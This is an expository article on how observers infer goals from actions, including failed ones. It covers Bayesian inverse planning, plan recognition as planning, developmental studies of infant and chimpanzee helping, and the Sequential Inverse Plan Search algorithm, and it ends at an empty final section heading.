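# Recognising That an Agent Is Failing, and Helping It

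## Goals, plans and how an observer infers them

Goal inference is working out what someone wants from what they do. People do it all day without noticing, and can often do it even when the attempt they are watching is going badly. Cognitive scientists study how people do this. Researchers in artificial intelligence, who usually call it goal recognition or plan recognition, try to build machines that can do it too, often so that the machines can help.

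A woman is hurrying across a railway station with a suitcase that has an airline label on its handle. She is heading for platform 4, where a local train stands with its doors open. The airport train leaves from platform 9 in three minutes. A man on a bench sees all this and has to work out what she wants, whether she will get it, and whether he should do something. If she wants to go to the airport, she is about to fail, and shouting "platform 9!" would save her flight. But the label could be left over from a flight she took this morning, and she may be on her way home and doing fine.

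The man has to infer roughly what the woman is trying to do before he can judge whether she will fail. We call the woman the actor and the man, who watches and may step in, the helper.

### States, actions, goals and plans

We can define these terms exactly using a smaller station whose floor is a seven-by-seven grid of squares. The actor stands on the middle square, gate A is in the top left corner and gate B is in the top right.

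A *state* describes how things stand at one moment. Here it is just the square the actor is on, but in a richer example it would include what she carries and which doors are locked. An *action* takes her from one state to another. In this station she can step up, down, left or right, each at a cost of 1. A *goal* is a state she is trying to bring about, such as being at gate B. A *plan* is the sequence of actions she intends to take towards it, such as three steps right and then three steps up. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimal plan as one that reaches the goal at the smallest total cost. Twenty different plans reach gate B in six steps, the fewest possible.

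A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Go right until you reach the wall, then go up" is a policy. It still applies if a crowd pushes the actor onto a square that her plan didn't include. The *planner* is whatever turns her goal into actions, including its limits and errors. It might be a search program that always finds a shortest route, or a tired traveller who has forgotten that one exit is closed.

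Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that achieve it. Ramírez and Geffner (2009) call goal inference "planning in reverse" in *Plan Recognition as Planning*. The helper sees some of the agent's actions and tries to infer the goal. This is harder than planning because a few actions are usually consistent with many goals.

### What the helper gets to see

The helper almost never sees the whole attempt. If there is still time to help, the attempt isn't over, so he has seen at most its beginning. He may also have missed steps in the middle because a pillar blocked his view or he looked at his phone, or he may have misread a step, such as by mistaking platform 4 for platform 5. The term "partial observation" covers all of these cases.

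An observer who misses some of an actor's steps needs a rule for deciding which plans match the steps they did see. Ramírez and Geffner count a plan as a match if it contains all the observed actions in the order they were seen, with any other actions in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a matches sightings of b, d, a but not b, d, c. To handle mistaken sightings, *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) adds observation noise, which gives each fact about the state some chance of reaching the observer wrongly.

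Most methods also assume that watching takes no time or effort and that the helper has nothing else to do. Amato and Baisero object that real helpers have other work. Their example is a household robot that has to clean the bathroom and fetch food while working out which door a person is about to leave by. The robot sees the person only when nothing blocks its view, so what it misses depends on what it chooses to do.

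### Bayes' rule for goals

The standard way to go from actions to goals is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, how probable the goal was before the actor did anything. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, how probable these actions would be if that were her goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The helper multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each possible goal, then scales the products so they add up to 1.

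Suppose the actor in the small station is competent but not perfect. At each step, two of her four moves bring her closer to her gate, and she takes each of these with probability 0.45 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. The helper initially considers both gates equally probable, then sees her go up, right and right again.

| Step seen | Its probability if she wants gate A | Its probability if she wants gate B | Probability of gate B afterwards |
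|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | | 50% |
| up | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| right | 0.05 | 0.45 | 90% |
| right | 0.05 | 0.45 | 99% |

The step up is no evidence for gate B, because it is just as good a step towards gate A. A step is evidence only if it is more probable under one goal than the other. Each step to the right is nine times as probable under gate B as under gate A, so with equal priors, two such steps make the odds 81 to 1 in favour of gate B. If the prior favours gate A because nine travellers in ten use it at this hour, the same three steps give gate B a probability of 90%.

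So far nothing justifies the 0.45 and the 0.05. A helper needs such numbers for every goal and situation, including ones nobody has met, and there are two standard ways to get them.

### The Boltzmann-rational actor

One way is to derive the probability of each action from how good it is. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, use this formula for an action a in a state s, given a goal g:

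P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q, the value of the action, is the negative of the total cost the actor can expect if she takes it and then continues towards g. An actor who follows the formula is *Boltzmann-rational* (the Boltzmann distribution in physics has the same form). She chooses better actions exponentially more often than worse ones, and her only errors are random slips.

From the middle square, a good step has a value of −6, one step now and five to come. A bad step has a value of −8, because she must then undo it and still take six good steps. These values assume that she makes no slips afterwards, whereas Baker and colleagues include later slips in the cost. The gap is 2, so each good step is exp(2β) times as probable as each bad one. When β is about 1.1, this ratio is 9, which gives the probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 in the table.

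β sets how reliable the actor is, and with it how much the helper can read into a single step. At β = 0 she moves at random and the three steps reveal nothing. At β = 0.5 they put gate B at 88%. At β = 3 the odds are more than 160,000 to 1, and a helper that sure of the actor's competence would need a great deal of contrary evidence to recover from one misleading slip.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, tested whether people reason this way. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving around a wall towards one of three marked goals, stopped each animation part-way and asked how likely each goal was. In some versions the wall had a gap that gave a short cut to goal B. When the dot ignored the gap and went round the wall, people rated B less likely than when it took the same path round a solid wall. Bayes' rule predicts this difference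 if the actor is assumed to be roughly rational.

A model in which the actor keeps one fixed goal throughout correlated with people's ratings at 0.82. Allowing the goal to change along the way raised this to 0.97, but a crude rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. For most of the animations, the crude rule and the full calculation give similar answers. They differ when the latest step was ambiguous between A and B. In those cases people still used the earlier detour and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule made them about equally likely. So the evidence that people do something like inverse planning comes from a fairly small set of trials, though it is clear in those. The fixed-goal model did worst because it can only treat a turn in the path as noise, whereas people also consider that the actor may have changed her mind.

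### Plan recognition as planning

Baker and colleagues' formula has practical drawbacks because it requires the value of every action in every state for every goal, and an unbroken run of observed steps from the start. Ramírez and Geffner instead score whole plans, using an ordinary planning program that takes a goal and returns an efficient plan for it.

Their 2009 version is a yes-or-no test. For each goal, the helper compares the shortest possible plan with the shortest plan that fits the observed actions. If the two are the same length, the goal stays on the list. Otherwise, the helper removes it. After the moves up, right, right in the small station, the shortest fitting plan for gate B takes 6 steps, the same as the shortest possible plan, so gate B stays. The shortest fitting plan for gate A takes 10 steps, three out and seven back, while the shortest possible plan takes 6, so the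 helper removes gate A.

The test can handle gaps in the observations because the planning program fills them in. But a single wasted step makes it reject the actor's true goal. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* gave the example of an actor who wanders across an 11 by 11 grid and arrives at one of six goals. Her path is not part of a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 test rejects all six, including the one she reaches.

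Their remedy was to turn the cost comparison into a probability. Write O for the observed actions and Δ for the cost of the best plan that fits O minus the cost of the best plan that does *not* fit O, both for the same goal. Then

P(O | goal) / P(not O | goal) = exp(−β × Δ)

and Bayes' rule does the rest. For gate B, Δ is 0, since she could have reached it just as cheaply by another route, and P(O | goal) comes out at one half. For gate A, Δ is 4, and with β at 1.1 the likelihood is about 0.012. Gate B ends up at 98%, close to the answer from the step-by-step formula.

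Comparing with plans that don't fit the observations, rather than with the best plan overall, can separate goals that the 2009 test can't. Suppose a third gate, C, is straight above the actor, and she takes one step up. That step lies on a shortest route to each of the three gates, so the 2009 test doesn't favour any of them. She could have avoided the step without lengthening her route to A or B, but avoiding it on the way to C would have added two steps. The step is therefore stronger evidence for C, and the 2010 formula gives C a probability of 47%, against 26% each for A and B.

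The drawback of this simplicity is that the formula uses only the single best plan on each side and ignores how many there are. Of the twenty shortest routes to gate B, only three begin with up, right, right, so counting routes would give a likelihood of 0.15, whereas the formula gives 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, and defend the approximation for cases where low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and the best plans on the two sides differ in cost.

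In tests the program worked well on actors who planned well. In one task the actor followed an optimal plan to stack lettered blocks into one of 20 words, and the program was given some or all of her actions. With a tenth of the actions visible, the true word was always among the top-ranked ones, but on average six words tied for the top place. The average fell to 2.2 with half of the actions visible and 1.1 with all of them. These results took an exact planner 20 minutes or more per problem. A helper who plans badly can misjudge even an actor who plans well. When the program used a fast and careless planner, it needed under a minute, but it never ranked the true word top with a tenth of the actions visible, and did so only 73% of the time with all of them.

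### Why both need a competent actor

These ideas are still in use. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes a helper that turns cost differences into probabilities in much the same way, in a grid of rooms, keys and locked doors. In the paper's running example, the probability the helper assigns to the actor's true goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 within a few steps. The helper then fetches the right key and opens a door, and the actor reaches the goal in 11 steps instead of 17.

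They also tested actors who made random moves. With no random moves, actors needed 41 steps on average with this helper and 44 with a version that never tried to infer the goal. When half the moves were random, they needed 76 and 78. Both helpers were still far better than no helper (144 steps), but inferring the goal now helped very little.

The Boltzmann formula allows for random moves, but much human failure has other causes. The traveller may not have checked the board, or may have thought one step ahead when the task needed three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose own model allows for failed plans, point out that neither standard method accounts for how hard planning is, and that plan recognition as planning assumes the goal can always still be reached.

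If the woman with the suitcase does want to go to the airport but boards the local train, then once the doors close, no plan that includes this step catches her flight. The cost of the best fitting plan is therefore infinite, and the likelihood of what she did, given her true goal, is zero. The Boltzmann formula gives much the same answer, because boarding that train is about the worst action open to someone with a plane to catch. With either method, the man on the bench would conclude that she never wanted to fly. Children of eighteen months seem to do better than this, offering help to adults whose plans they have just seen fail.

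## What counts as failing, and what it can be mistaken for

An actor is failing if she has a goal and will not reach it without help. The goal has to be her own. If the woman with the suitcase is on her way home, she isn't failing when the airport train leaves without her. A burglar who can't open a window is failing, even though the owner of the house wants him to. Whether anyone should help an actor who is failing is a separate question.

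The woman can be failing without knowing it. If she does want the airport train, she has been failing since she turned towards platform 4, though she may feel calm. An observer who waits for signs of distress will miss failures like hers, which a single word could fix.

### Slips, detours and dead ends

Suppose gate B in the small station opens only for people with a ticket, and the ticket machine is in the bottom left corner. From the middle square, the best plan takes 18 steps, six to the machine and twelve from there to the gate.

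If the actor steps the wrong way once and steps back, she needs 20. This is a slip that she corrects. If she forgets about the ticket, walks to the gate and has to go back for one, she needs 30. This is a long detour, but she still gets there.

Now suppose the gate closes after 24 steps. Each step she takes towards it without a ticket adds two to her total, one out and one back. She can turn round after three such steps and still arrive just in time, but a fourth puts her in a dead end, a state from which she can't reach her goal without help. She will look entirely competent for two more steps before she finds out.

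The same walk can either delay her or make her fail, depending on when the gate closes, and her movements don't show which. Before the fourth step, failure is only likely, and how likely depends on whether she will remember the ticket in time. After the fourth step, failure is certain unless someone helps, although it doesn't happen until the gate shuts. A reminder is enough before the fourth step, but after it someone has to bring her a ticket or hold the gate.

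Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) drew the same distinctions in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, using animations of an actor trying to fetch a gem from a maze of locked doors. Each key works only once. In some animations the actor uses up every key she can get and can no longer reach the gem. In others she has to backtrack for a key, or takes a few wrong steps and corrects herself. How far an actor goes before turning round is a clue to what went wrong. In their example, someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys has probably made a slip, but if she gets as far as the bus stop, the fault was more likely in her plan. The difference matters to a helper because people usually correct their own slips, but may follow a flawed plan until they can no longer reach their goal.

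### What looks like failure

A man is twisting the lid of a jar of olives, and the lid is still on. He may be trying to open it and failing, but several other things could be going on.

| What he is doing | Example | What would tell it apart from a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | He wanted an olive, but the lid is stiff, so he puts the jar down and eats a cracker. | He has stopped trying, but if someone hands him the open jar, he takes an olive. |
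| Changing his mind | He remembers that dinner is in ten minutes. | He stops without having got stuck, and leaves the olives alone even if the jar is open. |
| Exploring | The lid is childproof and he wants to know how it works. | He tries things that couldn't open it, and loses interest once he understands it, open or not. |
| Playing | He is twisting the lid back and forth in time to music. | If the lid comes off, he puts it back on and starts again. |
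| Being unwilling | His daughter wants an olive before dinner, and he is stalling. | He isn't twisting hard, and if the lid comes loose she still gets no olive. |
| Pretending | He is acting weak so that his daughter can open the jar for him. | He watches her more than the lid, and opens the jar easily once she has left the room. |

The most useful way to test whether the man was failing to open the jar is to loosen the lid and see if he finishes opening it. He will if he was failing, but not if he had changed his mind or never wanted it open.

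A man who gives up on opening a jar is a borderline case of failing. His attempt did fail, but he is no longer pursuing the goal, so a helper who hands him the open jar revives a goal he had dropped. He may be glad of the help, or he may have been relieved to stop.

Pretence is the hardest to detect, because someone who pretends to fail deliberately produces the signs an observer looks for. Psychologists rely on this in most of the experiments below, in which an adult who can do the task acts as if he can't, and the children believe him.

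### Finishing what an adult could not

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-old children with five toys made in the laboratory, so none of the children could have seen one before. One was a small dumbbell that comes apart if you pull hard on both ends. The others were a loop to hang on a prong, a string of beads to drop into a cylinder, a square with a hole to fit over a peg, and a button to press with a stick.

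Ten children saw an adult do each of these things properly. Another ten saw him try and fail three times. With the dumbbell, for example, his hand slipped off one end, then the other, then the first again. He showed no disappointment and said nothing, so his repeated attempts were the only sign that he meant to do something else. A third group was just given the toys. A fourth watched him handle them for the same length of time without trying to achieve anything; for example, he pushed the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

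The children who had seen only failures did what the adult had been trying to do in 80% of cases, compared with 76% for those who had seen it done properly and 24% and 20% for the two control groups. The children who had seen failures were also quick. They took 5.1 seconds on average, against 4.0 for those who had seen successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Eight of the ten children who had seen failures got it right with the first toy, so they hadn't needed several rounds to learn the game.

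Of the ten children who watched the aimless handling, nine copied at least one of the pointless movements. So children of this age do copy an adult's literal actions when those actions have no apparent goal. But after watching failed attempts, they mostly did what the adult had been trying to do.

Alternatively, the children may have worked out what to do from the toys themselves. A child who sees someone drop a loop next to a prong has had her attention drawn to both parts, and may work out the rest without thinking about what the adult wanted. Meltzoff's handling control partly answers this objection, since the adult moved the stick right over the button and slid the loop past the prong. But with the beads he stayed ten centimetres away from the cylinder. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' behavioral reenactment of "failed attempts"*, pursued the objection with new conditions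 that emphasised what the objects could do, or how close together the parts were. When they counted only each infant's first action, the infants who had seen a full demonstration did best. So the similar results for failed and successful demonstrations may be partly due to the 20 seconds that the children had to play.

Meltzoff's second experiment is harder to explain this way. He showed 30 children a person failing to pull the dumbbell apart, and showed another 30 a machine whose pincers made the same movements and slipped off the same way. The children watched both equally closely, and neither seemed to frighten them. Afterwards, 60% of those who had seen the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had seen the machine. The children evidently didn't infer the goal from the movements alone, although the experiment used only one toy and one rather odd machine.

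Meltzoff concluded that children this age see goals behind the movements of people but not of objects, but they may see goals behind some objects' movements too. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, a geometric shape approaches a barrier, travels up and down it and then knocks into it repeatedly, as if to force a way through. Infants could help by lifting it over, and did. Exploration could be mistaken for helping here, since a curious infant might lift the shape just to see what happens, so in the control the barrier had a gap. The shape travelled up and down as before but passed the gap by, which suggests that it was not trying to get to the other side. An infant who was only exploring would have lifted it just as readily in the control. The shape may have given some sign, which Meltzoff's pincers did not, that it was going somewhere of its own accord.

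### Can't or won't

An adult who is holding a toy and doesn't hand it over may be refusing to give it or failing to. In *Unwilling versus Unable*, Behne and colleagues (2005) had a woman pass toys to infants. Sometimes she didn't deliver a toy, either because she was unwilling, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself, or because she was unable, for instance because she dropped it. An infant who cared only about getting the toy would have reacted the same way in both cases. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reached and looked away in ways that showed more impatience when she was unwilling. Infants of 6 months showed no such difference.

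Teasing doesn't look much like dropping, so the infants might have been reacting to the movement alone. In an earlier experiment with chimpanzees, *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) reduced this problem by pairing each of three kinds of refusal with a matching kind of inability. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes one pair, in which a human either teased the chimpanzee with food or clumsily dropped it. The food moved in much the same way in both cases, and the human looked in the same places. The chimpanzees still left sooner when the human was unwilling, and did more before they left. Schünemann, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action*, adapted the test for dogs, which also told the two apart. Some sensitivity to the difference between can't and won't is therefore not especially advanced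 or unique to humans.

Young children consider people's intentions when choosing whom to help. In *Intention-Mediated Selective Helping in Infancy*, Dunfield and Kuhlmeier (2010) found that 21-month-olds preferred to help an adult who had meant to give them a toy over one who hadn't, even if the toy had never reached them.

### The closed cabinet

Meltzoff's children finished the adult's task, but with a toy that was now in their own hands, and perhaps for their own amusement. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, wanted to know whether children of the same age would do it for the adult. They tested 24 infants of 18 months with ten tasks in which a man they had just met got into difficulty. Each task had a control version that looked much the same but in which he needed no help. These four show the range:

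| Task | The man is failing | Control: he needs no help | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops a marker by accident and can't reach it. | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose. | Handing it to him |
| Cabinet | He wants to put magazines into a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors. | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. | Opening the doors |
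| Book | A book slips off as he tries to add it to a stack. | He places the book next to the stack. | Putting it on the stack |
| Flap | A spoon falls into a box, and he tries to reach it through a small hole, unaware of a flap in the side. | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose. | Using the flap |

The cabinet control is the cleverest of these, because the man bumps into the cabinet in nearly the same way in both versions and only his apparent goal differs. Helping at the cabinet also requires more of the child than handing over the marker, because she has to do something the man hasn't tried to do rather than just complete his reach.

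Each infant saw five tasks in the failing version and the other five in the control version, so twelve infants saw each version of each task. For the first ten seconds after the mishap, the man looked only at the object. Then he looked back and forth between the object and the infant, and after twenty seconds he also named his problem ("My marker!"). He never asked for help, and never thanked or rewarded anyone.

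In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man was failing than in the control. These were three reaching tasks and the cabinet, books and flap tasks. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, though this was fairly easy with five chances each. Their speed is more impressive. They took 5.2 seconds on average, and 84% of the helping came within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at them.

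Bridgers and Gweon (2018) discuss the other four tasks in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*. In one, the man tried to fix the last three clips to a board and failed. Children put them on for him, but they did the same in the control, a false alarm that perhaps arose because a row with three clips missing looks unfinished whatever the man does. In two others, almost no one helped, although his goal was obvious. He wanted to sit on a chair with a bottle on it, or to get blocks out of a box when a rake would have done it. Children had practised opening the cabinet and lifting the flap, but had never used the rake or cleared the chair. When he reached for his own cap, they may have been unsure whether they were allowed to touch it. Bridgers and Gweon call these comparisons speculative, but they make it risky to conclude from a child's inaction that she hasn't noticed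 the failure.

The same problem arises with the chimpanzees. Warneken and Tomasello gave the tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar caretaker as the person needing help. All three fetched things she was reaching for. Out of 13 possible occasions in each version, one chimpanzee did so 5 times when she was failing and never in the control. Another did so 10 times when she was failing and 3 times in the control, and the third 9 times and never. They took 12.9 seconds on average, longer than the infants, and the caretaker had to call them by name more often to keep their attention.

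None of the three chimpanzees helped reliably with obstacles, wrong results or wrong methods. They did no better on two further tasks that made the problem more obvious and gave them more time to respond. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that chimpanzees are willing to help but less able to see what is needed. They can see both the goal and the remedy when someone reaches for an object, but have to infer them when a man bumps into a cabinet.

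Three chimpanzees are too few to show what the species can do, and these three knew the person well. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, therefore tested chimpanzees living semi-free in a Ugandan sanctuary, with a human they hardly knew. The human reached through the bars for a stick that was too far away. The chimpanzees fetched it as often as 18-month-olds did in a similar test, with or without a reward, and kept helping when it took more effort. In a third experiment, they used a newly learned skill to let another chimpanzee reach food. These results remove most of the doubt about whether chimpanzees are willing to help. But the tests with humans were again reaching tasks, so they don't show whether a chimpanzee would understand the cabinet task.

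### How well the findings have held up

Reaching for a dropped object is now a standard test of infant helping, and the basic result is solid. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024), a review, reports that infants in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru helped in such tasks from their second year without being asked or rewarded, but did little or nothing in the controls. Rates of helping differ between cultures and between set-ups. In *Prevalence and characteristics of infants prosocial helping*, more than 80% of 153 infants helped an adult retrieve things at 12 months. In *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* (2023), about 53% of 18-month-olds returned a dropped pen. The experimenter in that study never made eye contact and showed no distress, so the children who helped were responding only to her reaching for the pen and not getting it.

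Effort also affects whether toddlers help. In *Toddlers' Helping Behavior Is Affected by the Effortful Costs* (2024), 48 Canadian children aged 21 to 36 months were more likely to help, and did so more quickly, when helping took less strength or thought. Willingness to help also varies between species. Mukhopadhyay (2026) reports in *Cats, unlike dogs and toddlers, help you only when it helps them* that dogs spontaneously help a struggling human much as toddlers do, whereas cats help only when they benefit. A cat's failure to help therefore doesn't show whether it noticed that its owner was in trouble.

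The harder tasks have been tested much less. Bridgers and Gweon note that few later studies used such a wide range of tasks, and that most chose ones already known to draw a lot of help. People remember the scene with the closed cabinet, and computer scientists at MIT took it as a model for machines that can infer goals from failed plans. One of them, quoted in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, describes the larger aim as "to reverse-engineer 18-month-old human common-sense". But much of the evidence for the scene comes from the original comparison of twelve infants with twelve others.

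### What the helping children had noticed

A child who opens a cabinet for a man with his hands full may simply like opening doors. Earlier researchers had watched toddlers join in with sweeping and tidying, but had no comparison in which nobody needed help, so those children might just have enjoyed the activity. Warneken and Tomasello designed their controls with this in mind. A child who likes opening doors should also open them when nobody needs help, and the infants mostly didn't. A liking for order, at least in its simple form, doesn't explain the results either, because a marker on the floor is equally out of place whether the man dropped it or threw it.

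A wish for company is harder to rule out, because handing someone a marker is a good way to start a game with him. But most of the infants acted before the man looked at them. Older toddlers also help when they get little company from it. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), they help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them, and children of 25 and 28 months help even when the adult is facing away, doesn't know that anything is wrong, and so shows no sign of struggling.

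In *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) tried to test children's motive for helping more directly by measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal. Two-year-olds watched an adult drop a crayon or a can that she needed. Some could help her, some had to watch someone else help, and some saw nobody help. Pupils were widest in the last group and about the same in the other two. Children who wanted company or credit should have been less satisfied when someone else helped, so Hepach and colleagues concluded that children want the person to be helped.

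The critique *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* (2017) argues that other motives predict the same changes in pupil size. A child who wants to join in is excited while there is still a chance to, and a child who wants order is bothered while the can is on the floor. Another possibility is goal contagion, in which the child adopts the adult's goal as her own. According to *The Sense of Commitment*, people may at first represent a goal simply as an outcome to bring about, without recording whose it is. The child at the cabinet would then want the magazines to be inside it, with little regard for the man.

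Whether infants recognise failure doesn't depend much on which of these motives is right, because a child must infer a goal before either catching it or feeling concern. A gap in the original controls matters more. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* points out that they compare a man who wants the marker and can't get it with a man who doesn't want it, but don't include a man who wants it and can easily get it himself. An infant could pass every test by noticing what the man wants, without considering whether he will succeed alone.

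To test this, the experimenter presented 101 children with two adults at once, one who needed help and one who didn't. The three-and-a-half-year-olds preferred to help the adult in need, but the 18-month-olds showed no preference. A failure to find a preference can have many causes, and perhaps the younger children couldn't keep track of two adults at once. But if the result is right, 18-month-olds are better at the first part of helping, inferring the goal, than at the second, judging whether the actor needs help.

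They are somewhat sensitive to need, however. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024), 16-month-olds watched one character help someone with a hard task and another help someone with an easy one, and they preferred the first. The 12-month-olds in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) were surprised when a character took a needless detour after a helper had cleared his path, so they had understood where he was going. But they gave no sign of understanding that the helper was trying to make things easier for him.

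## Inferring a goal from a plan that fails

A toddler who opens the cabinet has inferred what the man wants from an attempt that was bound to fail. The two standard models, the Boltzmann formula and plan recognition as planning, can't make this inference. In both, a move that makes a goal unreachable counts as evidence that the actor never had that goal.

### A key spent too early

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues study this problem in Doors, Keys & Gems, the maze puzzle with single-use keys that Alanqary and colleagues later used in their experiments.

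Suppose a small maze has two gems. One lies in the open, and the other is behind two locked doors in a row. The actor has one single-use key, and a locked side room contains two more. To reach the gem behind the doors, she has to unlock the side room first and use the keys inside on the two doors. Instead, she uses her key on the first of the two doors. She now has no key for the second door or the side room, so she can't reach that gem.

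Most people watching would say that she wanted the locked gem and didn't think far enough ahead. To reach the same conclusion with Bayes' rule, a helper needs to know how probable her move was under each goal. Say that an actor who plans only a little way ahead would make it with probability 0.30 if she wanted the locked gem and 0.02 if she wanted the open one. With equal priors, the locked gem then gets 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94%. Other assumptions about the actor give very different answers (all the numbers are illustrative):

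| What the helper assumes about the actor | Probability of the move if she wants the locked gem | Probability of the move if she wants the open gem | Probability of the locked gem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plans only a little way ahead | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% |
| She makes random errors, equally often whatever she wants | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% |
| She never makes her own goal unreachable | 0 | 0.02 | 0% |

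A helper who starts from the last assumption can't recover, even if the actor stands at the second door for ten minutes rattling the handle. The helper has given the actor's true goal a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any later likelihood still gives zero.

Allowing for random errors stops the helper from ruling out the locked gem, but gives him no reason to favour it. A failed plan is evidence for a goal only if actors with that goal are more likely than others to fail in that way. The failure can still be rare among them. If its probability were 0.03 for actors who wanted the locked gem and 0.002 for those who wanted the open one, the locked gem would also get 94%. With the original probabilities, the locked gem would still get 63% if nine in ten actors wanted the open gem.

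The Boltzmann formula does worse than assuming all mistakes are equally likely, because it makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. Unlocking the door wastes a few steps for an actor who wants the open gem, but ruins the attempt of one who wants the locked gem. Under the formula, the move is therefore evidence that the actor wants the open gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested both standard models on actors who had failed in this way. In one maze, an actor who wanted a blue gem used up her only key and could no longer reach any of the three gems. Plan recognition as planning had already ruled out the red gem, but after the failure it rated all three equally likely again. The Boltzmann model had rated the red gem most likely from early on, because it was the quickest to reach, and still did after the failure. In a second maze, the actor could still reach a yellow gem after his mistake,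 and plan recognition as planning inferred that this gem was his goal.

People are much better than the Boltzmann model at inferring a goal from a failing plan. Alanqary and colleagues showed 18 people an actor who unlocked the first of two doors to a red gem when she should have collected more keys. The participants recognised her goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see that she wouldn't reach the gem. At the same moment, the model's probability that she wanted the red gem fell.

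### A planner that thinks only so far ahead

To get a number like 0.30, the helper needs a model of how a sensible actor makes a bad plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a bounded planner, which plans a limited way ahead, acts, then plans again.

Each time the actor plans, the model first draws a random search budget, which is the number of states she will consider before she stops thinking. In most of the tests, after each state she has a 5% chance of being tempted to stop, and she stops the second time this happens. The budget therefore follows a negative binomial distribution. She considers 38 states on average, but about one time in ten she considers fewer than ten.

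She then searches for a plan with a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state it could look at next, A* computes a total, f, by adding the length of the path there to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always picks the state with the lowest f. The noisy version picks each state with a probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), so it sometimes picks a less promising one. At the usual setting, γ = 0.1, a state that looks one step worse is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. The noise therefore mostly breaks ties, and the actor's serious mistakes come from her limited budget and her estimate of distance.

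In the mazes, that estimate ignores locked doors. To the actor with one key, the squares beyond the first door seem very close to the gem, while the side room seems to be in the wrong direction. She therefore searches towards the first door, and considers the side room only if she searches long enough to run out of promising squares near the gem.

The search stops when its budget runs out, and the route to the last state it examined becomes a partial plan. The actor follows this plan without further thought until she completes it or something unexpected happens, then plans again with a new budget. If her first search stopped just beyond the first door, she walks there, using up her key. She discovers that she is stuck only when she plans again.

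A helper can now estimate the probabilities by simulation. He runs the planner 100 times with the locked gem as its goal. Suppose that in 70 runs it looks far enough ahead to find the side room, and in the other 30 it uses the key on the first door. With the open gem as its goal, it nearly always walks straight there.

A planning mistake can also explain a long run of bad steps, which random slips can't plausibly explain. In the small station, a wrong step was one-ninth as probable as a right one. If every wrong step is a separate slip, walking ten steps the wrong way is about 3.5 billion times less probable than walking ten steps the right way. A bounded planner can take the same ten wrong steps because of a single mistake in its plan.

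### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The helper can't see the actor's plan, so he has to consider every plan she might have:

P(goal | observations) ∝ P(goal) × the sum over all plans of P(plan | goal) × P(observations | plan)

Even a small maze allows far too many plans to sum over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum with an algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), which tracks a limited number of guesses as the actor moves. Each guess, or *particle*, consists of a goal and a plan for reaching it.

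Suppose the helper starts with 200 particles, 100 for each gem. At every step, SIPS first *extends* them, running the bounded planner only to continue plans that don't already cover the next step. The method is fast enough to use while the actor is still moving because it never has to work out in advance what she should do in every possible state.

Next, SIPS *reweights* the particles by how well they predicted what the helper saw. A particle that puts the actor one square away from her observed position has its weight divided by about 3,000. When the actor unlocks the first door, 30 particles for the locked gem and two for the open gem have predicted it. These 32 now hold nearly all the weight, so the helper gives the locked gem a probability of about 94%. Every particle includes a plan, so the helper can also forecast what the actor will do next and whether she will fail.

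After a while, most of the particles have almost no weight, and following them wastes computation. SIPS therefore *resamples*, drawing a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, so that good guesses are copied and bad ones are dropped. In the tests, it did this when the effective number of particles fell below a quarter of the total.

Resampling may discard the true goal. For example, an actor who seems to be heading for the yellow gem may turn back for a second key, which she needs only for the blue one. If no particles for the blue gem are left by then, reweighting can't bring them back. SIPS therefore also *rejuvenates* its particles with two kinds of change. It can switch a particle to another goal, preferably one near the actor's current position, and simulate her whole walk again. Or it can keep the goal, find roughly where the particle's path departed from the real one, and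 plan again from there. SIPS accepts or rejects each change using a standard statistical rule, Metropolis–Hastings, so that the changes don't bias the probabilities.

### How well it works

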